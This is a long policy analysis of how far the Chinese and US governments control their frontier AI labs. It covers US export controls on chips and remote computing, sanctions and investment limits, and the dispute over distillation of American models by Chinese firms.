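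Cyber operations give officials the clearest reason to want control. A model that could find software flaws before anyone else would give its holder ways into foreign networks. If the lab published the weights, foreign governments, criminals and the Party's opponents at home would get the same ability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) collects four of the newsletter's writers' forecasts of what Beijing would do when a Chinese lab matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. One of them, Jordan, argued that publishing such a model would bring China only diffuse benefits, such as good publicity and trouble for Western AI companies, and would harm a security apparatus that does not want to share hacking tools.

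The armed forces would have a different reason to want control of a lab. A military that plans its operations around a model needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it or object to how officers use it. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this argument about the Pentagon, but it applies equally to the PLA. The PLA's known purchases are too small and experimental to justify taking over a lab. It would have more reason to want a takeover if its cyber units or commanders came to depend on a model that nobody else could supply.

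The Party also worries about political stability, though chatbots may threaten it less than social media does. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, points out that a chatbot's remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. Officials would worry much more about a model that let a small group break into government systems.

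Singer and Sheehan's account of recent history offers some support for expecting tighter control. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition in 2020 and 2021, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. During those years, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8bn and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the Chinese economy was weak, officials softened their rules to help Chinese labs catch up.

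If that pattern holds, a Chinese lead would bring a new round of restrictions. But the pattern is based on only a few policy shifts, and the crackdown had other causes, including Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality. Singer and Sheehan were unsure what would follow DeepSeek's success in early 2025, because confidence in Chinese technology had risen while the economy stayed weak, and the two had previously moved together.

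*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), illustrates how far centralisation could go. In it, China sends all the new AI chips it can make or smuggle in from Taiwan to a single "Centralized Development Zone". The site holds millions of chips and a tenth of the world's computing power for AI, about as much as one top American lab. The scenario is not evidence of what Beijing intends, and nobody has publicly identified such a site. In late 2026 the leading Chinese labs were still buying or renting their own computing power, some of it abroad. But the scenario does show that in a national project, the state would have to decide which researchers got the chips, and most companies would have to go without.

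In *AI 2027*, China centralises AI development because it is falling behind. A government that is ahead has reasons to restrict its labs, so that its best model and the people who built it don't leave the country, but a government that fears defeat has a stronger reason to mobilise its labs by pooling the country's chips and researchers. Even then, it may not do so. After ChatGPT showed how far behind China was, officials eased the rules and left the labs to compete, and DeepSeek emerged from that period.

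### What Beijing did as the models improved

The four ChinaTalk writers gave these probabilities for how the first Chinese model at the level of Mythos would reach users:

| Writer | The lab releases it with little interference | Ministries and trusted companies get it first | The state keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
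| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Aqib thought an ordinary release was more likely after Moonshot published Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. Jordan thought Xi had learned from the earlier crackdown that the state could not produce breakthroughs by itself. Irene Zhang thought secrecy was more likely than most people assume. China kept its early nuclear and satellite programmes highly classified and built whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from foreign powers. A model would be easier to hide, because outsiders cannot tell which chips are inside a data centre or how heavily they are used.

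Even in the scenario where the state keeps the model, the lab still sells weaker models to the public while vetted staff build stronger ones for the government. Jordan called this nationalisation, and it would partly fit the definition, because the state would run the most important work but would not own the business.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison, provided a partial test in August of whether a Chinese lead would tighten state control. Z.ai warned some organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. Nobody has reported that ministries received the model early. The outcome was therefore closest to an ordinary release, but the government did arrange to manage the software flaws that Z.ai's models found. Officials had less need to keep the model secret if they could see those flaws before the software's makers fixed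 them.

The release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would happen if China took the lead. American labs already had stronger models, so keeping GLM-5.3 secret would not have preserved a Chinese advantage.

The labs became more cautious in the autumn, after MOFCOM proposed its export controls. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. An NDRC official said in early November that China intended to build security measures into AI development.

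The timing suggests that officials influenced these choices, but the companies had reasons of their own. Alibaba had already kept its largest model of 2025 closed, and a closed model is easier to charge for. The companies also had reason to worry about misuse. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models were reaching the point where they could do real harm. Beijing has also let releases continue. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new export registration within about a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

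### Why Beijing might stop short of a takeover

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it can already steer one through licences, data rules, government contracts, access to computing power and informal instructions. A takeover would add formal ownership but could damage the organisation that made the model valuable. Engineers might leave for another company or start their own. Managers would spend more time reporting to officials, and researchers would have less freedom to try ideas that might fail. A nationalised lab could fall behind even if it had first claim on the state's chips.

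ChinaTalk describes a similar problem in its scenario where ministries get the model first. Each official knows they could be blamed for an attack if they approve the release, but nobody will blame them for ordering another test. So the evaluation drags on until American progress forces a decision.

The talent argument is persuasive for a lab in a close race, because a few months' delay could lose it the lead. It is less persuasive if China leads by a year or more and can tolerate some disruption. Travel controls also weaken the argument, since an engineer who needs permission to go abroad cannot easily join a foreign lab. And if AI systems come to do most AI research, as they do in *AI 2027*, a government might worry less about upsetting human researchers and more about who controls the data centre.

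The Cairo Review names five circumstances in which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or political unrest.
- China faces a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its supply of computing power.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies that have different priorities.
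- Labs use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

A Chinese lead would most directly affect the first circumstance, and even then the lab would have to resist. The essay considers the fourth perhaps the most important, and China is the one at risk of falling behind there. The fifth is already partly present, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad. Beijing has responded by pressing firms to use Chinese chips and dismantle offshore holding companies, but it has left the owners in place.

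Even in these circumstances, the essay predicts that officials would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over computing power and partnerships with state laboratories. They would formally nationalise the lab only if those measures failed. This is a good argument against expecting Beijing to buy out or expropriate the shareholders, but it should reassure foreign governments only a little. If officials decide who can use the model, allocate the chips and approve each release, they are running the lab regardless of who owns the shares. State control is therefore most likely to come through a series of separate instructions, which outsiders might not notice until several were in place.

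### Signs that the companies act on their own

Rivalry among Chinese AI companies makes a single national lab harder to create. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build competing models, and the start-ups recruit one another's researchers. A national project would need these companies to share their methods and hand over chips, probably for the benefit of whichever company the government had chosen to lead it.

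Local governments would also have something to lose. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have their own programmes for general-purpose AI, and the north-eastern industrial province of Liaoning aims to have an AI industry worth 100bn yuan by 2027. Zhejiang's officials would not want DeepSeek to move to a site in another province. This rivalry shows that the party-state is not a single planner. That doesn't mean the companies are free of it, because provincial officials are also part of the state.

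In one case, labs appear to have acted against the state's interests, which is better evidence of independence. On September 10th 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through roughly 190m exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151m, Moonshot for about 23m and DeepSeek for more than 12.1m, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

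Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides writing their own test questions, passed live customer conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, so a Chinese official or company that typed a question into a Chinese chatbot may have unknowingly sent it to an American lab.

The CAC summoned all seven companies and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies' offices to interview executives and staff. The officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. When the story broke on September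 22nd, the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

If Anthropic's account is right, two of China's best-known labs took a serious security risk for a commercial advantage, and the regulator learned of it from a foreign competitor. That would be unlikely if the state directed their daily work. Anthropic has an interest in making its rivals look bad, but the reported inquiry suggests that Chinese officials took the accusation seriously. It also shows that they can respond quickly, since the CAC questioned the companies' leaders within twelve days. The CAC can also order a product withdrawn without a court's permission.

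Police inspections also suggest that supervision is close but compliance is uneven. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security said that more than 60% of the companies it had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data (Global Times, *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, 2026). One leading developer did not know that its suppliers had hired and trained the people who labelled its data. Most operators had concentrated on preventing inappropriate answers and neglected controls on how data moved. They seem to have focused on what the CAC tests before launch.

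### Whether Beijing already runs a general AI project

Some analysts believe the Chinese state has already made the leading labs part of a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Johnson (2025) makes this argument most fully in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation.

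Johnson traces the goal of AGI through official documents and institutions. The State Council's 2017 plan included research on "general" AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to seek disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier. The Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and Anhui and Shanghai later started their own programmes. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan called for AI throughout industry, science and government, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI are two parts of one state-directed strategy. Companies such as Alibaba turn the research into products, while the state provides computing centres, standards and money.

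State-funded researchers are also trying approaches that differ from the commercial labs'. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan to supplement large models with AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and Huawei are involved in the project, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide.

The sceptics read many of the same policies differently, and ChinaTalk set out their case in a staged debate in early 2025. The Politburo first used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, but the term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months later the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task, unlike specialised systems. The industry ministry included the term in a funding programme alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse.

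The budgets were modest too. An official AI "megaproject" split about $300m among dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry's programme aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips each, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1trn yuan ($140bn) over five years, but that also had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The pledge came to about $28bn a year, while OpenAI's Stargate project was aiming for $100bn a year on data centres alone.

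Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They saw no sign of Chinese investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project and found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They thought Beijing mainly wanted AI to raise productivity and reduce the economy's dependence on cheap exports.

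Both sides were describing 2025, and some of the sceptics' figures are now out of date. ChinaTalk pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up with outside investors was valued at more than $3.3bn. The following year, DeepSeek's first funding round valued it at over $50bn. But most of the new money came from DeepSeek's founder and private companies, so the increase shows that Chinese investors now take frontier AI seriously, not that the state has organised a project to build it.

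Johnson is right that general AI is an official ambition, and the documents he cites show that Beijing's interest extends beyond factory robots and surveillance. He is less convincing when he treats the ambition as a single directed project. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, and he sometimes infers AGI from references to AI agents or large models. A plan for every industry to adopt AI also does not set a lab's research agenda. ChinaTalk suggested the better test of whether the government or large investors start to concentrate resources and speak differently about the goal. Without those changes, Chinese AI looks like a set of competing companies that the state encourages, partly finances and sometimes restrains.

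### American pressure on American labs

The United States has also drawn its leading labs closer to the government. In 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety test results and information about large computing clusters. The Trump administration has gone further, partly because it wants the models for military and intelligence work.

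The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public in early 2026. Anthropic had already supplied Claude for classified government work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses of a product it had sold. Anthropic's refusal was narrow, and the company supported other national security work. According to the Cairo Review, it placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, to help with cyber operations against China, and in June the NSA was reported to be using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

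On June 12th 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1st (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's strongest model. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic complied but maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

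An executive order from the same month created a more orderly procedure. Labs may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release so that officials can test it in secret. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But executives have reportedly concluded that the government expects early access, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. American labs are in a similar position to a Chinese developer that files a "voluntary" safety report because officials would notice if it didn't.

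President Trump has also shown interest in having the government own part of the AI industry. His administration reportedly discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and other labs before they sold shares to the public, according to a June 2026 article in The Wire China. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A stake in OpenAI would resemble the Chinese state AI fund's investment in DeepSeek.

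According to an essay in the Cairo Review, American labs will probably become more like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, classified projects and obligations to the government in a crisis. Full nationalisation would raise hard questions about compensation and constitutional rights, and the labs are closely tied to cloud companies, chip orders and energy contracts. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, but the essay treats this as an early sign of contingency planning.

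The public record of military cooperation is more extensive for American labs than for Chinese ones. In June, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. The later allegations about Zhipu make that judgement less secure, and Chinese secrecy means that a lack of evidence proves less about Chinese labs than about American ones. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a Chinese lab must be closer to its country's armed forces than Anthropic or OpenAI is to America's.

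Each country's analysts tend to see the other's labs as part of the state. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's principles limit its use of strategic technology. American analysts often describe Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. A large lead on either side would strengthen these suspicions and could prompt the trailing government to take closer control of its own labs.

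### Courts, legislatures, the press and open refusal

The Chinese and American governments want similar things from their labs, including early access, a say over releases and help with security work. The countries differ more in what a company can do when it disagrees with the government.

American labs can publicly refuse or dispute government demands. Anthropic announced what it would not let the Pentagon do with Claude, and it disputed the reasons for the Fable 5 order while obeying it. No leading Chinese lab is known to have openly refused the PLA or the security services. Chinese companies do bargain with the state, as they did over the CAC's rules on generative AI, but mostly in private. Private bargaining works better for draft regulations than for a secret demand, because the company has no time to find allies and may not disclose the demand.

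An American company can also sue, and judges who do not answer to the president can block an official order. This makes officials more careful to stay within their legal authority even when nobody goes to court. On paper, a Chinese company can sue too, but Chinese judges answer to the Party that leads the agency it would be suing. The difference would matter most in a long dispute, such as an attempt to take over a lab or force it to remove its safeguards permanently, and less in an emergency. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and a competitor may release a better model before a court has heard all the evidence in such a case.

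Congress can investigate officials, withhold money and change the law, and members of the opposing party have an incentive to do so. China's legislature does not independently check the Party leadership. But the president did not need a vote in Congress for the American measures of 2026, which relied on an executive order and existing export-control powers. Until Congress writes clearer rules, a lab's protection depends heavily on how officials choose to use laws meant for other purposes.

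Customers of an American lab are more likely than those of a Chinese lab to learn that the government has intervened, though not necessarily why. Journalists reported Amazon's role in the Fable 5 affair and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic while both were unresolved. The CAC's inquiry also became public, but through an American publication that cited anonymous sources. The Chinese police published their inspection results without naming the leading developer they criticised. On the American side, much of the evidence behind the June order remains classified or in dispute.

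The protections are weakest where an American lab wants something from the government. Labs need chips, electricity, building permits and help in foreign markets, and many want military contracts. A company could conclude that it would lose more by publicly fighting the government over one model than by quietly cooperating. Secret work is also hard for outsiders to check in either country, because employees with security clearances cannot freely discuss it.

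The difference is even smaller for users in other countries. A customer in Frankfurt had no more say in the Fable 5 order than in a Chinese ministry's decision to delay an export licence. But the customer knew within hours that the American government was responsible, and could read Anthropic's objections.

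## Restricting chips, cloud computing, investment and the copying of models

Western governments can restrict the chips, cloud computing, foreign money and foreign models that a lab in Hangzhou uses, though they cannot change who has authority over it. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to hold back China's AI industry. These controls forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. American officials designed the policy for a rival that was behind, and it would work less well if China were ahead.

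### How denial is meant to work

A lab trains a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using specialised memory and machines from a handful of toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. A government can try to limit a foreign lab at four stages:

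- *Chip-making equipment.* Without the best machines, Chinese factories make slower chips and fewer of them.
- *Finished chips.* A ban on sales keeps the best foreign chips out of Chinese data centres.
- *Rented computing.* A lab that cannot buy chips may still use them over the internet in another country.
- *Model outputs.* A lab short of compute can save some of it by distilling a stronger model.

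The controls cover civilian companies because American officials doubted that they could restrict the PLA alone. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, links this doubt to China's policy of military-civil fusion. In its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended its controls to more chip-making equipment produced abroad with American technology.

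Chinese companies and their suppliers have repeatedly found ways around the controls. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the first rules relied heavily on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which manufacturers could lower or understate. Officials also underestimated what a lab could do with many weaker chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor much more advanced than the controls were supposed to let China produce.

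### The rules on selling and renting chips

The best Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. In January 2026 BIS began judging applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the main conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyers must screen their own customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. The US government never agreed to sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

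Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing began to let in some for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them to China. At the end of 2026 it was making no sales there, although American rules still permitted some.

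Chinese companies could get better chips by renting them abroad. A 2023 American rule barred exporting such chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres then multiplied in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to serve Chinese customers.

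BIS restricted this business with an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19th 2026, before the public had commented on it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12m units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A lab needs far more chips than that for a frontier model.

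A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several connected data centres, because BIS counts them together. American-owned data centres get no exemption. Those that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17th 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which would help online shops but not a lab training a chatbot.

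The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS may impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

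The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had long advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had asked Congress for authority over such services through the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12th 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of its rule.

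Three other bills would tighten the controls. The AI OVERWATCH and SCALE bills target lawful Chinese access to advanced American chips and computing, and the MATCH bill targets chip-making tools. None is known to have become law. Any that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### How large the compute gap is

About 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply as equivalent to 2.8m Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.8m to 4.8m. That is about 14% of the 20m produced by the leading chip designers. ChinaTalk's share is higher than Epoch AI's partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent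 abroad.

The gap between the largest training runs is wider. In October 2026 the largest known Chinese run had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI put the largest known American run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much. Compute for frontier training has grown roughly fivefold a year, so the gap equals about two years' growth. But Chinese models are only six to ten months behind in capability. Chinese labs train with newer methods than American labs had two years ago, and Grok 4 probably used its compute inefficiently. Distillation has probably helped too.

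Export controls explain only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53bn in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650bn in 2026 alone, as Chan told a House committee that April.

Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reports to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone to China illegally or disappeared by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, the researchers estimate the true number at between 290,000 and 1.6m, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 also show that China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports to China.

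China also relies on computing capacity rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that foreign data centres would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, and 31% a year later. The forecast for 2027 came before BIS restricted these rentals. About three-quarters of the foreign capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

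Chinese factories cannot yet replace these sources. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier (2026) calculates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

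Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of a large model. This remains uncertain because job postings do not show how much compute the labs have or how they use it. Zhipu trained an image generator entirely on Chinese chips, but it was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. The delivery company Meituan may be an exception. It says that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

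### Distillation as a policy problem

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, as CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out. American labs object when competitors open accounts under false names and collect answers in bulk. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16m exchanges. By September its accusations covered seven companies and about 190m exchanges. OpenAI and Google have published similar complaints. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the labs' complaint as breach of contract, because their terms of service forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

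China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. But evidence of distillation comes from Chinese sources as well as American companies. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers in which researchers described distilling leading models, sometimes without permission. These papers support the claim that the practice is widespread, but they do not show how much any particular model owes to it.

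Distillation probably reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One test used DeepSeek's R1 to train smaller Qwen models. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with a similar number of active parameters scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%. About 4bn tokens (fragments of text) can be enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100bn from Claude. But a model also learns to reason through trial and error, so a lab still has to do much of that training itself.

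*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation had cut this lead roughly in half. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly additional compute improves a model's abilities.

Others think American officials underrate the Chinese labs. A White House memo of April 2026 said that distilled models do well on selected tests without matching the originals overall. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. After Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, the company's head told The Information that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing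 models".

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in Congress in April, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian distillers and consider blacklisting them or imposing financial sanctions. The House select committee on China also wanted the Justice Department to consider prosecutions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

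Labs can act against copying without a new law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspicious accounts, and American labs increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek was struggling with these defences by late November.

### Blacklists, sanctions and investment limits

Four American measures can apply to a particular company or its investors, with very different effects.

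| Measure | Whom it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek since 2019; Zhipu since January 2025 | Exporters need a licence to supply American technology, and BIS often refuses |
| List of Chinese military companies (Pentagon) | Huawei; Tencent and CATL since January 2025 | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with them; others may still trade with them |
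| Full financial sanctions (Treasury) | Anyone the Treasury names under emergency powers | Americans must freeze their assets and stop dealing with them |
| Outbound investment rules (Treasury) | Chinese developers of certain AI systems, chips and quantum technology | Americans may not make some investments and must report others |

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 nineteen months after the United States added it to the Entity List. The listing makes it illegal to ship American chips to Zhipu without a licence, but does not prevent the company from publishing models, raising money in Hong Kong or hiring engineers. CNN has also reported suspicions that Zhipu trained on Nvidia chips despite the listing.

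Listed companies have sometimes bought restricted goods through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change weeks later, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on November 10th 2026, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

Full financial sanctions would do much more damage, because foreign banks and cloud companies also avoid sanctioned firms for fear of losing access to dollars. Such sanctions would hurt Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than DeepSeek, which raises money at home and gives away its models.

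Since January 2025, US investment rules have barred Americans from funding Chinese companies to develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the largest Chinese models exceed. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so an American can still buy stock in Zhipu or MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange. The US government wanted to deny Chinese labs American investors' contacts and advice as well as their money. The limits matter less to a company like DeepSeek that can find enough investors in China.

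### Would the restrictions slow a Chinese leader?

If a Chinese lab took a clear lead in 2027, no export control could take away the finished model or switch off the chips already in China. The measures in this section could only slow development of the next model, and some would take years to do that.

Cutting off rented computing would work fastest. If China lost the 24% of its capacity that is abroad, the remaining chips would need about a third longer to do the same work. Labs that rely heavily on foreign data centres would lose more. Moonshot, for example, might release major models only half as often. Zhipu has reportedly delayed a release since the November rule. But the United States can cut this supply only once, and if the rule works, the leading lab will have adjusted to the loss by the time it takes the lead.

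Stopping the supply of new chips would take longer to work, because installed chips last for years. Nvidia has already stopped its licensed sales, so the main remaining step is to catch more smugglers. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory would take the longest. They would determine how many chips Huawei could make in 2028 or 2029, but would hardly affect a model due in six months.

The effect of the controls also depends on how the Chinese lab got ahead. If American labs had paused, the controls would still limit how far ahead a Chinese company could get. If China had built enough good chips at home, a ban on Nvidia sales would achieve little. And if a lab had found a much more efficient way to train models, its shortage of chips would evidently not have kept it from taking the lead.

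Even then, compute would help the Americans catch up. Epoch AI points out that labs with more chips can copy methods from labs with fewer, especially when those labs publish their work. Once American labs had worked out the method, a new training run might take three months, and they could use many times more compute than the Chinese leader. A Chinese leader would also need chips to serve customers and to run its own AI systems as researchers. The controls would therefore do more to shorten a Chinese lead than to prevent one.

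Measures against distillation would be almost useless, because the Chinese lab would have no stronger model to copy. American labs might instead want to learn from the Chinese model's outputs, which would be easy if the lab published the weights.

Anthropic argues for acting while the United States is ahead. It says stopping distillation and the evasion of chip restrictions could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. As a competitor, Anthropic would benefit from both measures, but the Institute for Progress estimates a lead of 13 months without distillation, which is at the lower end of Anthropic's range.

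### The case against the controls

Critics argue that the controls have given China a reason to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that keeping American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. The Trump administration made a similar argument when it allowed H200 sales, saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Chinese chips have since taken most of the domestic market, according to James.

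The shortage of compute has also encouraged Chinese labs to get more from each chip, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that open models let Chinese labs build on one another's work and stay close to the frontier despite the shortage.

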